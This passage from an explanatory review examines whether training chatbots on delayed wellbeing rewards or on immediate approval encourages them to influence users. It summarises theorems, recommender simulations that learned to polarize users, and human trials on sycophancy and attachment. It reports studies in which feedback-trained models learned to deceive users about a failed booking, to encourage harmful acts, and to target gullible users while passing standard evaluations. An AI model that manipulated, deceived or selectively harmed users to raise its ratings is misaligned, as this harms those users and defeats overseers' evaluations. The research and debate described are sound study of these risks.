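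Informally, if training counts enough steps, a system has an incentive to change someone whenever her average ratings after the change would be higher than any policy could get from her without it. The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influencing action and then follows π. The number of steps on that route and the reward lost along it are both fixed. The advantage afterwards grows by about ε per step, so it eventually exceeds that loss.

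Strong initial resistance therefore only delays the point at which influence increases total reward. If Bob's first rating were −10,000 instead of −100, influence would still increase total reward at horizons of 113 steps or more. If each reply counts as a step, that is fewer than six of the Sunday conversations.

Theorem 1 doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers his old views when the system leaves him alone. The same conclusion holds in his case because the system loses no reward by keeping him a believer after the first step. Real changes of mind may fade, and a system that has to give up reward to maintain them may never gain more than it loses. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the horizon must be in any particular case, or whether a training algorithm would find the optimal policy. A six-month horizon could be too short for some kinds of influence to increase total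 reward and much longer than others need.

For a delayed wellbeing reward, it matters most that the theorem is about ratings that accumulate over time. A developer who trains only on the week-26 survey doesn't count what the woman thought of the conversations along the way, so displeasing her in week 3 lowers the reward only if she still minds at week 26. Such a survey resembles the final-reward objective, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy under that objective manipulates Bob even with a horizon of one step. Adding per-turn approval to the survey would bring back an early penalty for displeasing her, but Theorem 1 suggests that such a penalty delays influence more reliably than it prevents it.

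### Influence that a longer horizon discourages

By contrast, a longer horizon discourages clickbait. In the version Carroll and colleagues use, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or a misleading headline. The headline gets a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that chooses each item by its immediate reward picks clickbait whenever the user still trusts the recommendations, while one that looks further ahead picks news.

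In an invented example, a trusting reader gives clickbait 6 points and news 5, while a disillusioned reader gives clickbait 1 and news 2. Over one step with a trusting reader, clickbait scores one point more than news. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news scores only 6 + 2 = 8, because the clickbait disillusions the reader, while two news items score 10. The longer horizon removes the incentive to start with clickbait without the developer having to define or penalize it.

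However, news followed by clickbait earns 5 + 6 = 11, which beats both. Over a fixed number of steps, the best policy behaves well until the last step and then exploits the user's trust, because later rewards don't count in training. The problem goes away if the recommender replans at every step, looking the same number of steps ahead each time, since it never reaches a last step. Carroll and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of horizon, the length of a fixed episode and the planning depth, and show that they can lead to different behaviour.

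A six-month period that ends with a survey is a fixed episode, so training doesn't count anything that happens afterwards. In week 25, the chatbot could encourage a user to quit her job without having another. The survey would capture her relief but not her running out of money in week 30. The chatbot could also delay a difficult conversation until after the survey. Surveying people at dates the system can't predict would reduce the incentive to time its influence this way, but it would still miss harm that appeared only after the last possible date.

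A longer horizon discourages harmful influence only when the harm eventually lowers the reward. If the reward is engagement, a longer horizon may discourage misleading headlines, because disappointed users click less. It may not discourage compulsive app checking, because users with that habit keep clicking. If the reward came from a wellbeing survey instead, compulsive checking would lower it when users came to resent the habit, but not when they no longer noticed it.

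Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender, report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait and that its test was successful. They also describe a hypothetical recommender that stops favouring clickbait when its horizon is lengthened, but can then learn that building an addictive habit is an effective strategy. They don't claim that this happened at YouTube, and they consider it an open question whether current recommenders find harmful long-term strategies.

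YouTube's 2016 system shows how hard it can be to tell what horizon a product has. According to Carroll and colleagues, it chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The choice was myopic, but the prediction covered the rest of the session. A company that keeps retraining such a system on new data repeats the policy iteration loop described above, so Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest period in the metric as the effective horizon. They add that poor predictions, changing users and filters for variety may weaken the effect in practice.

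Influence can be worthwhile over a middle range of horizons but not over shorter or longer ones. In another of the paper's examples, the system commits at the start to either influence or inaction. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, before it takes effect. It then earns 9 points in the next step, 8 in the one after, and so on, with the reward eventually falling below zero.

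| Horizon | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With these numbers, influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. If each step were a week, lengthening the horizon from one month to three would create an incentive for influence, and extending it to six months would remove that incentive. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which the best policy keeps switching as the horizon grows, depending on whether the horizon is odd or even. They expect simpler patterns in practice, and think many kinds of influence will go from impossible to possible but not worthwhile, and then to worthwhile at all longer horizons.

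A chatbot can influence someone in many ways, which take different amounts of time to raise its training reward. Flattery may raise the reward within a single reply, lowered expectations after two months, and dependence after a year. A developer who chooses a horizon to avoid rewarding one of these could end up rewarding another.

### Selection between models as a longer horizon

A system trained with a short horizon may still behave as if its horizon were longer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on very small learning problems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, as a recommender does when it changes what its users like. The algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its performance. The researchers call the incentive hidden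 if the algorithm learns to behave as though the opportunity didn't exist, and revealed if it would learn to take the opportunity, given enough capacity and experience. Myopic training is supposed to keep such incentives hidden.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
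|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so it increases the total discounted reward whenever the discount factor is above one half. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so a properly myopic learner should defect. Cooperation in this test represents any sacrifice of present reward to bring about a more profitable situation later, such as a recommender's effort to change a user's tastes, rather than good behaviour.

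The other test involves prediction. A learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes its immediate expected error. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but lets the learner predict the first number perfectly at the next step.

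Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests and almost never took advantage of the later benefit. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but the outer loop compared learners by their reward on the last step of each interval, when those that had been cooperating benefited from their previous move. The loop therefore copied cooperative learners more often, and large populations frequently failed the tests.

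Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. Population-based training failed even when the interval was one step. Krueger and colleagues suspected that this was due to a correlation, since a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and so has a higher reward. When they replaced the outer loop with one that added up rewards over the whole interval, failures appeared only with intervals longer than one step. A longer timescale was therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but it wasn't the only cause of failure.

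The correlation could also mislead an algorithm that had no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, failed in three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, where it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so its estimate for defecting came mostly from defecting after a defection, which scored −½, and its estimate for cooperating came mostly from cooperating after cooperation, which scored 0. Cooperating therefore seemed about as good as defecting, even though it always scored half a point less on the current step.

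Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. If one learner cooperates, the next one in that copy benefits, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. For a chatbot, this might mean giving each user a different candidate model every week. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, except with small populations and very short intervals, where learners still cooperated in up to 20% of moves.

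Another experiment used a simulated news recommender that predicted which article a user would click. Showing an article about a topic always increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Each of the 20 runs used 20 learners, with selection every ten steps. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Context swapping didn't work well in this setting.

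Companies that develop chatbots run outer loops too, such as Meta's week-long comparisons of releases and Chai's tests of how many users returned on day 30. If a developer follows the proposal to use surveys first for evaluation, and keeps the model whose users give the best answers at week 26, it is selecting over a half-year horizon. A model that gets better answers by lowering people's expectations has an advantage in that comparison, even if survey answers were never used in training.

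This selection is much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Choosing the best of eight releases conveys no more information than three yes-or-no answers, which is too little to teach a model a detailed plan for handling a particular user. But it is enough to favour a model that is generally more soothing or more demanding. The selection becomes stronger if the company compares many candidates, repeats the process often or automates it.

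### A recommender that learned to polarize

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) gave a learner a long horizon and a simulated public that it could change. They define "user tampering" as influencing a person's preferences or opinions to increase later engagement. Under their definition, a recommender exploits an opportunity for user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

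Their simulated recommender offered a user 30 political articles in a row, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. Each user had a separate probability of clicking on articles from each source. A user with strong left-wing views, for instance, started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers built in one kind of influence. Showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. The researchers based this on a finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization among social media users.

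Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five kinds of user, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and evaluated it over 10,000 episodes with each. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode trying out centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, it kept recommending what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with four kinds of user not included in training.

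Recommending opposing articles first yields more clicks only if the horizon is long enough. Suppose that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise a strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75. Those eight bring in 0.8 expected clicks in total, and each left-wing article afterwards brings in 0.75, compared with 0.4 per article if the recommender had shown left-wing articles throughout. The total number of expected clicks is higher with this strategy from the fifteenth article onwards, and after 30 articles it is 17.3 instead of 12. A recommender with a horizon of one would never start with the right-wing articles. The figure of eight is made up, and Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the episode at 30 articles, so their simulation doesn't show how long the horizon must be for the strategy to be worthwhile. *MONA* later varied the horizon directly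 in a small grid world.

Polarizing people gained the recommender little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with the source that had done best, and the total reward was similar. This concerned them further because repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy even though an acceptable one was available for about the same reward. The comparison isn't completely clean, because a random start also includes some polarizing articles. Still, it suggests that a developer who could recognize the harmful policy might give up little reward by ruling it out.

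### What simulated users can show

In all of these studies, the researchers decided in advance how users would change. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that their recommender shifts its users by construction. They tested whether the choice of training algorithm changes how much it does so. Carroll and colleagues likewise defend their small examples as proofs that an objective can fail. One counterexample refutes the claim that a short horizon always prevents influence, whether or not Bob resembles a real person.

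These examples can't establish how often such failures happen or how large they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstract compared with an industrial recommender, and say it contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on their work, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for moving users' political beliefs. He says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

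Simulated users also make learning much easier. The political recommender had three actions, and its users all followed the same simple rule. A chatbot has vastly more possible replies, its users respond differently from one another, and a survey reward is much noisier, so an incentive that is obvious in a simulation might be undetectable in the chatbot's data. The result about 60% accuracy supports this, since weaker learners in that recommender didn't exploit the opportunity. For the same reason, a trial with a weak model may give little reassurance about a stronger one.

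Developers may turn to simulated users for training because each episode with real people would take half a year. The simulator's mistakes would then shape what the chatbot learns. If simulated users become more content whenever the chatbot tells them to expect less, it will learn to tell them that, whether or not real people react the same way. If simulated users never become dependent, the chatbot can't learn from them that dependence is harmful, however long the horizon.

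Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation suggests a check. A developer could train one chatbot with simulated users whose beliefs and standards respond to its replies, and a second with users whose beliefs and standards develop the same way whatever it says. Differences between the two chatbots' replies, beyond the variation between repeated training runs, would show where the first had learned to get reward by changing its users. Some of those differences would be help that a wellbeing reward is meant to encourage, so someone would still have to read the replies and judge which kinds of change were acceptable.

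## Evidence that approval in the moment misses lasting benefit

Simulations can't show whether the replies that real people like are bad for them, and the case for a delayed wellbeing reward depends on whether they are. If the replies people approved of also helped them months later, a developer could keep training on thumbs-ups and avoid the cost of a six-month survey and the incentives that come with training on it.

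### The argument for an opt-in mode

In a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Anderson and colleagues argue that what pleases people often differs from what helps them. They would still train on immediate approval for tasks like coding, because people can judge the result at once. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner can't immediately judge the answer. She may prefer the answer she was hoping for, and training on her preference makes that kind of answer more common.

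They expect the result to be sycophancy, which they define as "unjustified agreement or endorsement". A sycophantic chatbot accepts the user's version of events even when the evidence is weak, and endorses plans even when they are risky. Sycophancy differs from empathy, because a chatbot can tell the woman who is unhappy at work that her frustration makes sense without agreeing that her manager is out to get her. But when raters choose the warmer of two replies, they don't tell the developer whether they liked the sympathy or the agreement, so training strengthens both.

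Anderson and colleagues argue that people trust human advisers, such as therapists who question a client's story and mentors who call a bad idea bad, partly because they will say unwelcome things. They want providers to offer an opt-in wellbeing mode meant to earn trust in the same way.

In this mode, the user would pick a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges her. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and respond by slowing down or pointing them out. The provider would disclose what the mode was optimized for and repeat the same tests after each major update.

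Anderson and colleagues want training for the mode to balance several goals, including support, truthfulness and the user's agency, and to set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. Of the signals they suggest, the easiest to collect are available immediately. A developer could score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check that these scores predict later outcomes. But a provider could build the mode this way without ever computing a reward from how its users were doing months later.

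### What people like and how they fare weeks later

Researchers can test the premise by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different styles, recording how much they like the conversations, and measuring their wellbeing later. The strongest support would be a finding that people prefer one style in the moment but fare worse with it later.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closest to finding one. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults were assigned either no chatbot or one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed their views, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned their reasoning. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters.

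People who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and felt more understood. A developer choosing between the versions by these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one. But its users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral version, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family over the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic version (d = 0.19).

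This reversal is narrow. Social satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory measure, not a primary outcome. The researchers found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in time spent with others (d = −0.03), feeling understood by other people (d = −0.08) or intellectual humility (d = 0.01). Emotional wellbeing also did not differ between the three chatbots. This counts against the idea of a coach, since people felt no better after three weeks with a chatbot that argued than with one that agreed. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

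The drop in satisfaction seems to have come from a change in standards. Participants saw other people as much as before, but those who used the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction in the researchers' analysis. A chatbot trained only on approval could therefore shift its users' standards as a side effect.

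In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied friendliness rather than agreement. They found a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, that they could add or subtract in varying amounts. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings, and participants had short conversations with the model every weekday for four weeks.

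In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. First-session ratings therefore greatly overstated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions, although those versions still rated higher at the end. Participants found both kinds about equally helpful throughout. Appeal and attachment were highest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and lower at the strongest level. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from Llama's default to that moderate level.

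Attachment grew while the appeal faded. Participants who used relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100 on average, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. In a behavioural test at the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but this share didn't differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

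After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a sizeable average benefit or harm over that period unlikely, though a minority could still have fared badly. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They treat this as an early sign of dependence, but it is based on self-reports and isn't a diagnosis.

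Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the subject of conversation. People who talked about emotional and personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation with the chatbot. People who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off than this group, while those who discussed politics were somewhat better off. The researchers therefore suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm, although they didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other.

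The trial shows why the choice of measure matters as well as the delay. A developer who rewarded models for users' desire for more AI companionship after a month would favour the relationship-seeking versions, but would find almost no difference between the versions if the reward were based on users' emotional health.

### Advice that people follow without feeling better

A conversation may matter mainly through what it leads people to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this by having 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o once for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

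Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they followed it. But the advice didn't produce a lasting advantage in wellbeing. On a combined score from several questionnaires, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off (by 0.09) than the hobby group just after the conversation, and about the same at follow-up (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Between 6 and 8% of participants in each condition got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, with no sign that personal advice made this more or less likely.

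People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than people who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, so people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Anderson and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that current assistants don't serve people well in such matters, but it offers only limited support for their argument about training. Everyone talked to the same model, so the trial can't show that a differently trained one would have helped more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows only that people who talked about a problem were no better off two or three weeks later than people who talked about a hobby. Talking about a problem also felt worse at the time, so discomfort doesn't always bring a later benefit.

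A chatbot rewarded for improving someone's wellbeing over months will probably need to remember personal information about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalization directly. Over five days, 992 people had a daily conversation of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships with a chatbot that used summaries of earlier conversations, answers to a survey, or no personal information. At follow-up, participants whose chatbot had personal information did slightly better than those whose chatbot had none, by 0.05, but no better than the hobby group.

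Neither kind of personalization affected how close people felt to the chatbot, their confidence in their own abilities, or their regret about what they had shared or decided. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the survey), but all groups became more inclined to take it over the week. All groups also came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent. People with the memory-based or the unpersonalized chatbot became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but since everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show whether using one caused this. Its main results don't include a general measure of wellbeing, and five days would be a short time for wellbeing to change.

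| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Later result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364; three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Social satisfaction lower (d = 0.20); emotional wellbeing no different | Small harm on one measure |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028; four weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbot | Emotional health 0.00 SD; social health 0.04 SD | No benefit, with signs of dependence |
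| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302; one conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal problem or hobby | Wellbeing −0.02 | No added benefit |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992; five days | Personalized or unpersonalized chatbot | Confidence and regret no different | Neither harm nor benefit |

These researchers changed a model's instructions, its activations, its information about the user, or the subject of conversation, and then measured what happened. None of them trained a model on the later outcome.

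Other studies suggest that current assistants are better at long-term help than the argument implies. One is *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three of the position paper's four authors. The researchers took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with highly upvoted human replies, without telling them the source. The raters preferred the models' replies, and by a wider margin when they considered likely long-term benefit. These were forecasts, though, and nobody checked what happened to people who took the advice.

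*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of an app called Flourish that measured students' later wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell more steeply among those who had it. The app also benefited positive mood. A purpose-built product can apparently help where a general assistant doesn't. Because the trial tested a whole product, it can't show whether the way its makers trained the underlying model contributed to the gain.

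### Manipulation learned from quick feedback

Training on immediate ratings can also lead a chatbot to manipulate and deceive users, which is worse than bland reassurance. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and initially behaved well in almost all of the tests. The researchers collected ratings of conversations one or two turns long, retrained the chatbot to produce more of what users liked, and repeated the process.

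The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Users in therapy-style conversations gave good ratings when it supported what they wanted to do, so it began encouraging them to use drugs or commit violence. In another test, it tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel.

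In a third test, the chatbot could raise its ratings by influencing what users did between them. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it were programmed to have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Looking two steps ahead was enough to make this worthwhile.

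Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as some other cue distinguished the two groups. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, because they didn't cover the small group that received harmful encouragement.

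Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often reduced bad behaviour, but could also make it subtler. In the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and talked users out of travelling instead.

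When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write down its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Either way, developers can't rely on a chatbot's stated reasoning to judge whether it serves its users' wellbeing.

The researchers specified in advance that some users would reward harmful replies, and they describe the test with undecided users as unrealistic. The models were small and are now old, although the same pattern appeared in the Gemma 2 family, whose largest version had 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn manipulation from short-term feedback, but not how often commercial training produces such behaviour.

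The results are much weaker evidence about whether longer horizons are safer. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm over one or two, but training was very unstable, and they attributed the result to their method. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training methods improve. The targeting would also be a concern with a delayed reward, because a chatbot trained on the week-26 survey could learn to recognize users whose standards are easy to lower and try to lower only theirs.

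In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a different kind of harm caused by short-term rewards. In their model, a user's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated comfort brings relief but also adds to cumulative harm. They compared agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing. The agents trained on engagement gave immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state.

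That result depends on a harm they built into the simulation. It shows that if comfort does gradually harm people, an engagement reward won't discourage it. Trials with people are needed to test whether comfort from a chatbot has this effect, and Kirk and colleagues found no average change in a measure of social health that included loneliness. The designers of a simulation can also calculate the user's wellbeing directly, while a real developer has to rely on what the user reports.

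### Objections to the opt-in mode

One of the four objections Anderson and colleagues address is that many users want an assistant that simply does what they ask, and might find one that looks after their long-term interests intrusive. They reply that providers can leave the default unchanged and offer the wellbeing mode as an option. This protects people who don't want the mode but limits how many it can help. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. Someone who moves from a question about a spreadsheet to one about her marriage may never think to change the mode.

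Many people might also choose a sycophantic chatbot over the alternatives. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough to address this. Still, picking a favourite after three exchanges is a form of quick approval. People might choose differently if they knew that one option was meant to help them over the long term, and even without labels, nearly half chose one of the other two chatbots.

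Another objection is that the provider would impose its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see reasons for any disagreement, and be free to overrule the assistant or leave. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. These safeguards work best against pressure that a user notices, and less well if months of conversation gradually change what she wants, because the mode will then have partly shaped her decision about whether to stay in it.

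There is evidence that talking to an AI can change whether people later choose AI or human support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them to one at random. Participants rated support from AI as better only if they had chosen it, which favours an opt-in mode. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily personal conversations with AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans.

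A delayed reward could pose a particular threat to users' right to overrule the assistant. If users who ignore the assistant tend to report lower wellbeing at week 26, training would favour replies that make people less likely to ignore it. The button for leaving the mode would still work, but the assistant would have been rewarded for talking users out of pressing it.

Some critics think better product design would be enough, without changing how models are trained. Anderson and colleagues reply that design features would constantly work against a model trained to please, and that later rounds of optimization might gradually undo them. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that compares the two approaches. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove affirming language from GPT-4o's replies, which gave them a neutral chatbot for their trial, so a developer can change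 a chatbot's style considerably without retraining it. It is unclear whether such a change would survive years of commercial pressure.

The most relevant objection to a months-long reward is that later wellbeing is too noisy and too private to measure for training. Anderson and colleagues agree it is difficult, and propose collecting as little data as possible from users who volunteer. They add that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and receive less scrutiny. That is a good reason to measure later outcomes, but it doesn't show the measurements are good enough to train on. The trials kept most participants for a few weeks by paying them. If a chatbot relied on unpaid volunteers, its average survey score could rise because its unhappiest users stopped answering.

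### From a failed measure to a better reward

The trials also suggest how weak the training signal might be. Suppose that changing a chatbot's style improved emotional health by 0.05 standard deviations, the upper end of the interval that Kirk and colleagues found for relationship-seeking. By the same rule of thumb, detecting that improvement would take about 6,400 users in each of two groups, compared with about 30 for the much larger benefit in the invented example. Working out which replies produced the improvement would be even harder.

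Better styles could have larger effects than the ones researchers have tried. Effects might also build up over six months, or fade, as the appeal of the friendlier chatbots did. The longest of the four trials lasted four weeks, so none of them shows which would happen.

Evidence that approval misses lasting benefit therefore doesn't show that training on a delayed reward would work. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot avoided the drop in social satisfaction without being trained on later outcomes. Developers could also train on expert judgement or score replies for features linked to wellbeing, and either might work better than a survey at week 26. To find out, researchers would have to train one chatbot on approval, one on later wellbeing and one on expert judgement, and randomly assign people to them for at least six months. They would also need to judge the results by measures that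 none of the chatbots had been trained on. Otherwise, a chatbot that had only learned to raise survey scores would appear to have helped people.

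## The argument that short-sighted training is safer, and the replies

Training on approval can miss lasting benefit and can teach a chatbot to manipulate the people who rate it. Some AI safety researchers still want to reward only single actions, because they expect a faulty long-horizon reward to do more damage than faulty approval. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, proposed an influential version of this idea. In 2020, the safety researcher Richard Ngo criticized myopic training, and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied in its defense.

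Those who argued that short-sighted training is safer were mostly thinking of far more capable systems, which might take control away from people altogether. Some of their arguments are stronger when applied to a chatbot, and others are weaker.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano imagines an overseer called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour. A goal-directed system instead takes the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. In chess, a goal-directed system plays the moves it expects to win. Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, so its play is limited by whichever of Hugh and Arthur is the weaker player.

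In return, Hugh's mistakes do less damage. If he is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, and someone will probably notice. By contrast, a system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because people would try to correct it if they found out.

Together with Shah's replies to Ngo, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any reward for long-term outcomes that a developer can specify will contain errors.
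2. Long-horizon training favours whatever course of action earns the most reward in total, so a small error can make a harmful plan the best one. Gaining resources and avoiding interference help with almost any long-term aim, so many different errors lead to similar harmful plans.
3. If training reinforces each action only by approval of that action, an action earns nothing for what it makes possible later. Training reinforces a harmful plan only if the overseer approves of its steps.
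4. People disapprove of most harmful actions when they see them, so errors in approval usually lead to poor work and rarely to a harmful plan.
5. Approval of single actions is therefore safer than a long-horizon reward with errors of a similar size.

Shah gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI system earned points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. He argues that a person judging each move would not have approved of the circling. His argument is about which behaviour the training signal rewards, and he doesn't claim that approval training will give a model safe goals.

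### A hundred reassuring replies

The first two premises apply well to a week-26 survey. In the invented example, the survey could not distinguish a better life from a lower standard, and that was enough to make lowering the woman's expectations the highest-scoring policy. This harm is much smaller than the catastrophes Shah had in mind, but a popular chatbot could repeat it with a great many people.

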